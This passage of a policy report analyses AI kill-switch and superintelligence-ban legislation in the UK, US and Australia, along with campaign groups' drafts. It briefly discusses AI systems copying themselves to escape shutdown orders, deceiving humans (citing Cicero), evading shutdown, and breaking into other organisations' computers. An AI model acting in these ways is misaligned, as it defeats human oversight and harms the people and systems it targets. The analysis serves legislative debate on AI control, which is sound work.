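A single server with eight H100 chips could then run the copy. An order on Friday, or even on Monday afternoon, would shut down the original but leave the copy running. The switch can therefore work only while the authorities know where every copy is.

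### What a national switch can and cannot protect

The government objects that dangerous systems will mostly be abroad. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes a blunter version of this objection and adds that the superintelligences would come from the US. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (Monitor, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI, also understood the government's decision and thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the rest of the infrastructure.

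Clement-Jones has a narrower aim. He called the power a "vital safety net" that would let an accountable government stop a runaway system before it compromised national infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. That is a good argument for being able to shut down AI systems running in Britain, even though Britain cannot switch off computers abroad. It is a weak argument where superintelligence is concerned, because a superintelligent system would presumably foresee the order and copy itself first. Sobel has weakened the case by treating the two kinds of system together. He told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, but his amendment would work best against far less capable systems.

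Industry commentators quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* want British companies to rely less on foreign technology as well. That would bring more of the important systems under a minister's shutdown powers, but it would take years.

A better objection is that ministers may already have much of this power. The cyber bill would let them direct regulated bodies to take proportionate action against threats to national security, including "prospective" ones, according to an explanatory document from UK Parliament. This goes further than NC12, which requires a compromise to have already happened. Clement-Jones argued that the government lacks a "clear statutory power" to order an emergency shutdown. A clear power matters when a company's lawyers have minutes to decide whether an order is valid, but the larger gap is in the preparation rules.

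Under those rules, a hacker who took over the secure channel might be able to shut down British data centres. During the June debate, the chair of Parliament's national security committee warned about hidden kill switches in Chinese buses that could have disabled public transport in Norway and Denmark. A minister's switch would need very good protection, and preferably a person at the data centre to check each order before carrying it out.

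### Similar bills in the United States and Australia

The US AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 has sponsors from both parties. In September, TechRadar described the bill as still in the very early stages. An American switch would matter more than a British one because American companies develop most of the leading models.

California had come closer to a shutdown law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, was one of the bill's sponsors. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, but not copies outside their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

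In Australia, the independent MP Andrew Gee introduced the AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill on 7 September, a day before Sobel introduced his ban. Cowra Guardian (2026) reports that the bill would require certain advanced AI systems to have mechanisms for restricting, suspending or shutting them down, and would allow the government to intervene in serious circumstances. It would also stop the construction or major expansion of AI data centres until Parliament had established safeguards and expressly lifted the moratorium. Existing centres could keep operating.

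| Text | Who introduced it | Campaign group's part in drafting | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 | Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors | ControlAI worked on it with Sobel | Debated in June, no vote |
| Lords amendment | Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron | Builds on NC12 | Government opposed it in September |
| Section 29 of the UK superintelligence bill | Alex Sobel | ControlAI drew up the bill | Second reading almost certainly not reached |
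| US AI Kill Switch Act | Members of both parties | None publicly known | Very early stages in September |
| Australian bill | Andrew Gee, seconded by Dai Le | None publicly known | No further debate scheduled when reported |

Campaigners may have contributed to the American and Australian bills even though no drafter is known, since groups often advise legislators privately. But a politician could easily have had the idea alone, particularly after the incidents of July.

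### Why a switch appeals to people who oppose a ban

NC12's co-sponsors include John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne. They can agree on a shutdown power without agreeing about superintelligence. A legislator who considers human extinction by AI absurd may still worry about a cyberattack on a hospital. Apart from requiring preparation, the power would affect AI companies little until an emergency, whereas a ban would stop some of their work immediately. The power would also give ministers another option in a crisis instead of a permanent duty to enforce a ban.

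Support is broad but not large. More than 70 MPs and peers signed the September letter backing Sobel's ban, while 12 MPs sponsored NC12. Signing a letter, however, takes less commitment than sponsoring an amendment. The government rejected both proposals.

Others support a switch for reasons that have little to do with controlling AI. In Australia, the former deputy prime minister Michael McCormack called for a pause to consider how much water and electricity new data centres would use. Such allies could help Gee's bill, but they might lose interest once developers dealt with these local problems.

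The nickname "kill switch" helps explain the idea quickly but can frighten people who distrust governments. After critics used it for a US Senate cybersecurity bill in 2010, the sponsors reintroduced the bill the next year with an express ban on shutting down the internet. British ministers who share this unease could start with the preparation rules. The cyber bill already lets them set new security requirements for the organisations it covers, so they could probably make data centres practise an emergency shutdown without accepting NC12.

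## The US bill to ban superintelligence

US Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They want to stop the most advanced AI development before there is an emergency. The announcement made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

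The sponsors justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders' office also said the companies had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

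### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The bill contains two restrictions, which cover different systems and end in different ways.

| | Permanent ban | Temporary pause |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Superintelligence, and any AI with a listed "precursor" trait | AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations |
| What nobody could do | Develop, deploy, possess or fund them | Train, modify or fine-tune them, or deploy unreleased ones |
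| When it ends | When Congress repeals it | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has made its safety rules |

A large new model could fall under both restrictions, and a small one with a listed trait would fall only under the ban. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes warns against treating the pause, the new regulator and the ban as a single proposal. Legislators who dislike one of them might still vote for another.

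### Defining superintelligence and its precursors

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from 3 September, included AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The earlier wording would have banned human-level AI and arguably some products already on sale, since current models do as well as people at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics.

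The narrower wording is still hard to apply. A company's lawyer would need to know whether the comparison is with average people or leading experts. An AI that drafts contracts better than most people but worse than a good solicitor would exceed the first standard but not the second. The lawyer would also need a list of domains, because "most" is unclear until somebody decides which domains count.

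A second definition covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Like the similar definition in MIRI's draft agreement, it needs a rule that inspectors can apply. MIRI's draft uses compute limits, while Sanders and Casar's bill would ban AI with traits that might be warning signs.

The bill calls these traits superintelligence precursor characteristics. According to an article by Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine, it defines them as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The accounts in Reason, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* mention abilities to:

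- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- carry out unauthorised cyberattacks
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions
- evade shutdown commands

Under the bill, any one of the listed traits is enough to make an AI illegal, and deception is probably the easiest to find. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero, built to play the board game Diplomacy, misled human players about its plans. Cicero posed no danger to anyone outside the game, but a ban on any AI able to deceive humans would cover it. Adding a severity threshold, such as deception that could cause severe harm, would exclude game programs.

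### What developers could do with existing models

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the threshold for the pause counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the rule by switching the type of arithmetic. The threshold is ten times MIRI's cap. At the speed MIRI assumes, a site with 100,000 H100 chips would reach the bill's threshold in about 28 hours.

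Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone has been able to download since July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold. The table compares it with three other released models, using published estimates.

| Model | Training computation in FLOP | Position under the pause |
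|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Covered |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Not covered |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Not covered |

Companies rarely publish these totals now, but the largest training runs of 2025 were probably about 50 times the threshold. The bill therefore almost certainly covers the leading companies' current models, including Astra, which OpenAI released on the day Sanders announced the bill.

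During the pause, OpenAI could keep offering Astra but could not train it further or release a successor. Developers often correct a model's faults with further training. If users found a way to make Astra explain how to produce a nerve agent, OpenAI might be able to block their questions with a separate filter, but it could not train Astra to refuse them unless the law made an exception. The bill should allow security fixes if the developer shows that they do not make the model more capable.

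Under the bill, Meta could leave Llama 3.1 on its website, but nobody who downloaded it could legally adapt it. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on its own records would break the law, even if the training took only an afternoon on a few chips. MIRI's draft, by contrast, allows limited further training.

OpenAI could continue to modify gpt-oss-120B, and a long pause would encourage companies to put their effort into efficient models like this one. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, which could limit the problem. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 3 a year, the threshold would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year to stay as strict. Both smaller models in the table exceed that.

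The permanent ban could override all these permissions. If a court found that Astra could carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, OpenAI would have to withdraw it and could not keep a copy. The same would apply to an open model on a student's laptop.

### A new department

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit a plan before developing such a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientists would advise the department on its rules.

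The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it unusable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders and Casar also want officials to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Removing a capability is much harder than disconnecting a machine. Developers can train a model to stop displaying an ability, but researchers have repeatedly restored such abilities with a little further training.

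Full staffing is a poor condition for ending the pause because few government departments ever fill every post. A company could argue that the department was fully staffed once most jobs were filled, and a campaigner could argue that one vacancy kept the pause in force. A better condition would name the officials and testing facilities the department needs before it can begin work.

The president would appoint the department's head, presumably with the Senate's consent. A president who opposed the law could appoint someone who would issue weak rules within months, or leave the post empty. An empty post would prolong the pause, so a president friendly to AI companies would probably choose weak rules. An administration that took the job seriously would need much longer. Federal agencies usually take at least a year to write a major rule because they must publish a draft and consider public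 comments, and this department would also have to recruit staff. A pause of 18 months to two years seems a reasonable guess.

### Prison, industry bans and dissolution

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar say this is similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prosecutors would not need to prove intent, because the penalties also cover recklessness, which in American criminal law usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk.

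According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms are for certain decision-makers in companies and for "unaffiliated individuals". HK01 reports that employees who do not make the decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry. That is fairer to junior engineers than the UK bill, which could give them a life sentence. But it could treat amateurs very harshly. A hobbyist who recklessly kept a home copy of a model with a banned trait could spend 20 years in prison, even if an engineer who helped build the model only had to change careers.

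The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk explains that an offending company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize its intellectual property and other assets. This might deter a company that makes only AI, but Google also runs email, maps and a search engine that billions of people use, so its managers might doubt that any court would close it. Tom's Guide mentions a milder penalty, the loss of authorisation to operate. Prosecutors could use this more readily if it applied only to a company's AI work.

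### What ControlAI contributed

ControlAI advised the sponsors but apparently did not write the bill, although it had offered congressional offices a draft of its own. The strongest sign of its influence is the idea of a precursor, a term ControlAI's UK bill used in May. Both bills also restrict hacking, deception, help with dangerous weapons and automated AI research. But the definition in the American bill's one-page summary is close to one in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a testing bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Congressional staff often copy wording from earlier bills, so the resemblance to ControlAI's text is weak evidence of its influence.

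As Miotti describes it, ControlAI's proposal for the United States combines a ban on superintelligence with an international policy and would not restrict other AI development. Sanders and Casar's bill includes both, but it would also pause work on every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not the model was dangerous. ControlAI's UK bill has no such pause and does not create a regulator.

A bill closer to Miotti's description would probably attract more Republicans, since it would affect fewer companies and not need a new cabinet department. But it would offer less protection if superintelligence arrived sooner than expected, because developers could keep training larger models until one met its definition of superintelligence.

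### Does the ban already cover today's AI?

Schlangen argues in an article published on 19 November that the bill would "criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do". Much of the evidence comes from the sponsors' press release, in which they claim that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list of banned traits. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories are developing now.

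The sponsors seem to intend at least some of this. Casar said in the same press release that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", and gave as examples developing biochemical weapons and AI that takes over from humans in developing new AI. He also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

Casar did not contradict himself, because a bill can stop some systems and spare others. But the wider the ban reaches, the less it matters that the pause is temporary. If leading models already have a banned trait, they would remain illegal even after the department hires its staff and writes its rules. The department could not approve them until their developers removed the trait, which may be impossible without making the models much less useful. For example, an AI that is good at finding and fixing software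 faults will usually be good at exploiting them. Voters who supported a temporary pause might permanently lose access to the best models.

Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. Laws on dangerous materials often do the same. US law makes it a crime to possess certain biological agents even if nobody falls ill, but it allows possession for protective purposes and genuine research. A similar exception in the AI bill could protect security companies, universities and government testers. Such an exception would need conditions, because almost every AI developer could describe its work as research.

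A court may find the phrase "could lead to" too vague, because the US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what is illegal. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges could not tell which crimes qualified. Prosecutors would have an even harder time showing which characteristics could lead to a technology that nobody has built. If the six traits are only examples, a court might reject the general phrase and keep the list. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting the definition to the listed traits and letting the department add more.

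### China and the risk of stopping alone

President Trump's main argument against the bill's approach is competition with China. Roll Call reports that the day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and claimed that the United States was leading by a lot.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he replied that no other industry makes voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This gives a reason for making the rules compulsory, but it does not address what would happen if Chinese companies continued development.

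The bill's foreign policy provisions offer a better answer, requiring the department to work with the State Department towards international agreements that ban superintelligence. The sponsors also want export controls to help prevent anyone from building it abroad. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared the plan to Cold War agreements.

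In 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union. The two countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which suggests that stopping first does not rule out a treaty. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a much larger programme after signing it. Nixon could also take that risk because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If Trump is right that whoever wins superintelligence wins, the United States would have no comparable substitute for it.

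The likely length of the pause makes the problem worse. A new department could easily take 18 months to hire staff and write its rules, three times the American lead that Scher and colleagues estimate. The sponsors could reduce the risk by letting the president suspend the pause if intelligence agencies found that a Chinese project was about to overtake American ones, though a president who disliked the law might immediately claim to have found such a project.

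Export controls could also buy time by making it harder for Chinese companies to get chips. In November, members of both parties were trying to add stricter limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Export controls have broader support in Congress than any other part of the sponsors' programme, but many of their supporters want to beat China, not negotiate with it. The Chinese government would be less willing to discuss a ban if it thought the controls were meant to keep China permanently behind.

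### Who supports the bill

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. Scholz said the most likely outcome of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Such statements help the sponsors because critics cannot easily dismiss these employees as ignorant of the technology.

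Some likely allies were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had already asked Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable agreement on AI, so his hesitation suggests the bill goes too far even for some people who want strong limits. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded to Xi's visit by calling for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which is much less than a ban.

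Neither version of the bill had left committee by November. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Republicans controlled both chambers, so the sponsors could not expect a vote before the midterm elections.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original House sponsors, wrote that a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should top her party's agenda "on day 1".

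Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined two subjects, and many voters probably had data centres in mind. Landes counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centres, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed, and explains that they were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Those votes therefore do not show what voters think about superintelligence.

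The final margins were also too small to override a president. Lau and colleagues confirm the Democrats' 56 Senate seats, so a united party would still need 11 Republican senators. In the House they give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173, which is better than Wiblin's early count. An override there would need:

290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives

This could fall to 28, because three House seats were missing from the count. Trump would almost certainly veto the bill. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and the bill's charters and approvals would amount to such licensing. He will be president until January 2029, so he could veto the bill at any point in the next Congress.

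The current bill lapses on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar can reintroduce it as soon as the new Congress meets, but it will get new numbers and its supporters will have to sign on again. The two could also change the text before reintroducing it, without needing a committee to accept amendments.

Casar already seems to be considering a smaller bill. In an interview published on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be a really important priority and might win Republican votes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen, who reports the estimate in Reason, notes that the existing bill uses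 the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

The skinny bill would therefore need a definition that separates a researcher who uses AI to write code from a laboratory where AI runs the research. The "material autonomy" test in ControlAI's UK bill is a useful starting point. But Casar's staff would have to add a rule against human approval without real review, and decide how long a person must spend reviewing work that an AI produces in minutes.

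House Democrats have a competing approach. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and have it audited, according to Politico reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, co-chaired by members of both parties, also plans to help write bills. A disclosure requirement is more likely to pass in this Congress than a ban, and it would show legislators how much AI research already happens without human approval, so Casar could base his definition on what companies actually do.

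## What PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy asked legislators to do

Casar can ask Congress's lawyers to draft his skinny bill, but groups outside Congress have to decide how much of the legal text to write themselves. PauseAI publishes lists of measures and leaves the drafting to others. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small nonprofit that lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, wrote a complete bill. Apparently neither group found a legislator who would introduce its full programme.

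### PauseAI's treaty

PauseAI has revised its treaty proposal at least twice. PauseAI (2024) proposed pausing the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI (2025) instead called for a temporary pause on the most powerful general AI systems, and PauseAI (2026) added rules on who would control a superhuman system that proved safe.

PauseAI thinks ordinary treaty-making is too slow and too easy to veto. It wants a process that avoids both problems and brings in every country, above all the United States and China. These conditions are hard to combine. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to ban anti-personnel landmines without waiting for the consensus of the major powers, and 122 countries signed the treaty 14 months later. But the United States, China and Russia stayed out. If an AI treaty needs the United States and China, either can still stop it by refusing to join.

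PauseAI proposed an international AI Safety Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would approve training runs above a certain size and AI systems before their release. PauseAI gave one billion parameters as an example of that size. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion, and a hobbyist can now train a similar model for a few hundred dollars, so at that threshold the agency would have to process many applications for harmless models.

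A much stricter rule would apply to the most powerful general models, which developers could train only if their safety "can be guaranteed". In the 2025 version, a model falls under this rule if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP
- its developer expects it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects

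GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so the third condition probably keeps GPT-4 as the dividing line without naming it. It also covers models that the compute limit misses, such as R1, which took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 90.8% according to DeepSeek. Unlike a compute limit, a fixed exam score gets stricter over time because smaller and smaller models can reach it, so the rule could eventually cover models that run on a phone. A developer could also predict a low score, and PauseAI has no rule for a model that scores higher than its developer predicted.

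PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever solve the alignment problem. In that case it would never allow such training, so its temporary pause could become permanent. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, in October 2025, set an easier condition. It would lift a prohibition once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* describes that request as closely aligned with PauseAI's own.

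Under the 2026 version, a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system, including the instructions people give it and the values they instil in it. A small minimum size for the coalition might let a few governments block a useful medical system over an unrelated quarrel, while a large one would give small countries less protection, though MIRI's draft agreement gives most of them no vote at all.

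PauseAI argues that individual governments, especially the United States or California, should pause now rather than wait for the treaty. However, it does not expect them to maintain a pause for long if their rivals continue. It also supports national measures that would slow development by banning training on copyrighted material and holding developers liable for crimes that people commit with their AI systems.

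Both proposals may reach further than PauseAI intends. Its treaty exempts specialised AI, such as software that finds cancer in scans, but the copyright ban does not. Criminal law normally punishes people for crimes they intended or knowingly helped with, so a drafter would have to decide whether a developer is guilty when a customer uses its chatbot to write a fraudulent email.

| Measure | What PauseAI specifies | What a drafter would have to add |
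|---|---|---|
| Treaty | All countries, no single-country veto | Articles, and a rule for when it takes effect |
| Agency | Approval of releases and training runs | Members, voting rules and appeals |
| Limits on training | Three numerical conditions | Evidence that would count as a guarantee |
| Verification | Methods such as chip tracking and inspections | Inspectors' powers and penalties for cheating |
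| Copyright ban | No training on copyrighted material | Exceptions and penalties |
| Criminal liability | Developers answer for users' crimes | The degree of fault required |

None of these measures has legal text. The numerical conditions come closest, because a drafter could copy them into a clause.

### Volunteers on Capitol Hill

PauseAI US took three main requests to Congress in April 2026, according to a summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account. It asked for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, public statements from legislators about the risk of extinction, and support for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

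Only the last of these is a bill. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would regulate AI development without pausing it. Legislators unwilling to press the president for a treaty could still consider the two easier requests.

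PauseCon, which PauseAI US described as its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying, took place in Washington from 11 to 14 April. Volunteers were to attend workshops and then visit the offices of their representative and both senators. PauseAI said volunteers from across the country were meeting their representatives on 13 April, the day of a rally on the Capitol's west lawn.

PauseAI US does not seem to have published how many volunteers came or how many meetings they held. It has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states. If each of those states sent someone, the volunteers could have visited 50 Senate offices and at least 25 House offices in a few days. ControlAI took about nine months to brief staff at more than 90 congressional offices, though its meetings were probably more detailed.

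PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* is for people with almost no experience of advocacy, on the reasoning that members of Congress want to hear from constituents. A volunteer can truthfully tell a member that people in the district are worried, which a lobbyist from London cannot do. But volunteers have jobs, and a bill needs attention for months, so some of PauseAI's local organisers contact their representatives repeatedly. Other participants at PauseCon planned to do the same.

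### A letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI's best-known work with British legislators was an open letter about a promise Google DeepMind had already made. PauseAI UK's members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures, and PauseAI published the letter on 29 August 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 legislators had signed it.

The promise was part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, they agreed to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had helped test them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how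 it built and tested a model. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) noted that this also broke a promise Google had made at the White House in 2023. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release.

The signers, who included Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne, wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", according to TIME. They asked DeepMind to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a specific timeline for safety evaluations (MLex, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, 2025). They probably wanted the company to define deployment because Google had described the March version as experimental.

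DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The reply did not address the main complaint, that Google had published its safety information late. Legislators could easily sign the letter because they were only asking a company to keep its word. For the same reason, the letter could not compel DeepMind to do anything, and it gave the signers a good argument for turning voluntary commitments into law.

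PauseAI spent the following months preparing legislators for such a law. In October 2025, MPs and volunteers met in the Houses of Parliament to watch Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK spoke about the AI industry's lobbying against the bill. In December, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber. PauseAI UK says that it proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. It hoped to work with the same MPs on amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

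### A full statute with four tiers

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), first led by Thomas Larsen, says it aimed to give the government the power to shut down dangerous AI projects. It started with a draft bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which it put online in March 2024 and launched on 9 April. CAIP's *Release* (2024) describes a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, which would license the most dangerous AI systems.

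The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). He writes that it sorts AI systems into four tiers.

| Level of concern | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10²⁴ FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10²⁴ FLOP, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
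| High | Systems near the frontier, or with an ability that could pose a major security risk | Get permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | The agency would define these within 12 months | Meet special deployment rules, due within 30 months |

Under the bill, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would start in the medium tier. If it reached 80% on any of the listed benchmarks during training, the developer would have to stop and apply for permits. Three randomly chosen officials would have 60 days to score each application. If the developer applied for the hardware and training permits together, and later for the other two together, the officials could take 120 days in total without missing a deadline, though the bill allows for them being too busy to meet one. Makers of specialised systems, such as those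 for weather forecasting and fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

The officials would judge applications partly on the company's reputation and its ability to forecast what its model could do. The bill does not set a passing score. Zvi objected that a company could spend heavily on a system without knowing whether it would get a permit, and that the agency could favour insiders. He preferred more fixed requirements, but recognised that some discretion was necessary because companies would find ways around purely technical rules.

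Open models would have particular trouble getting a permit under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, because officials would consider whether the developer could monitor a system, shut it down and prevent risky modifications. A developer can do none of these things once anyone can download the system. The bill nevertheless forbids officials to refuse open models automatically and requires them to weigh the benefits of openness. Zvi Mowshowitz thought no high-concern open model could honestly pass.

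Under the bill, victims could sue developers for harm even if the developers had not been careless, and developers could not argue in their defence that nobody could have foreseen the system's behaviour. Someone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of about a year. A developer who expected a refusal would therefore be safer not applying, even though a licensing system needs developers to apply.

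The bill's emergency powers go well beyond the British shutdown amendment. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year without congressional approval, and the government could then suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier AI. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Another critic, Matt Mittelsteadt, objected to a clause that asks courts to amend any unconstitutional part instead of striking it down. Zvi defended the clause, but American judges usually refuse to rewrite statutes, so it might not have preserved much of the bill.

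### Why the bill never had a sponsor

On the day of the launch, Politico Pro reported that no member of Congress was sponsoring the bill, according to the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). There is no sign that anyone introduced it later. In *Model Legislation* (2024), the Center for AI Policy hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of the bill.

By July 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was promoting smaller measures on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers, and said that a short, divided election-year session made major legislation difficult (*CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, 2024). Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, believed that even binding safety rules for AI companies were near the limit of what Congress would discuss. Congressional offices also wanted to know which other groups supported a proposal, since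 few members sponsor a bill that looks certain to fail.

CAIP tried again in April 2025 with a bill that it hoped would suit Republicans better (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The bill would have exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, which would have spared almost every American company. But a fixed dollar limit exempts increasingly capable models over time, as a fixed FLOP limit does. Private auditors would have done much of the testing, and a new federal office would have reviewed their audits before issuing deployment permits.

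By then CAIP was running out of money, since it needed about $1.6 million a year, had about $150,000 left, and had been turned down by several funders. It wound down in mid-2025 after more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. A former employee later blamed both the funders' reluctance to pay for advocacy and CAIP's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly. In its last normal week, staff finished estimating what the model legislation would cost the government and companies, according to CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

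### A text or a sponsor

CAIP's experience suggests that a sponsor matters more than a finished text, at least in Congress. Two groups of senators started with far less text than CAIP and got further. Hawley and Blumenthal published only a one-page framework for regulating AI in September 2023 and introduced their testing bill two years later. Mitt Romney and three other senators published a two-page framework in April 2024, the same month as CAIP's launch, and had a bill by December.

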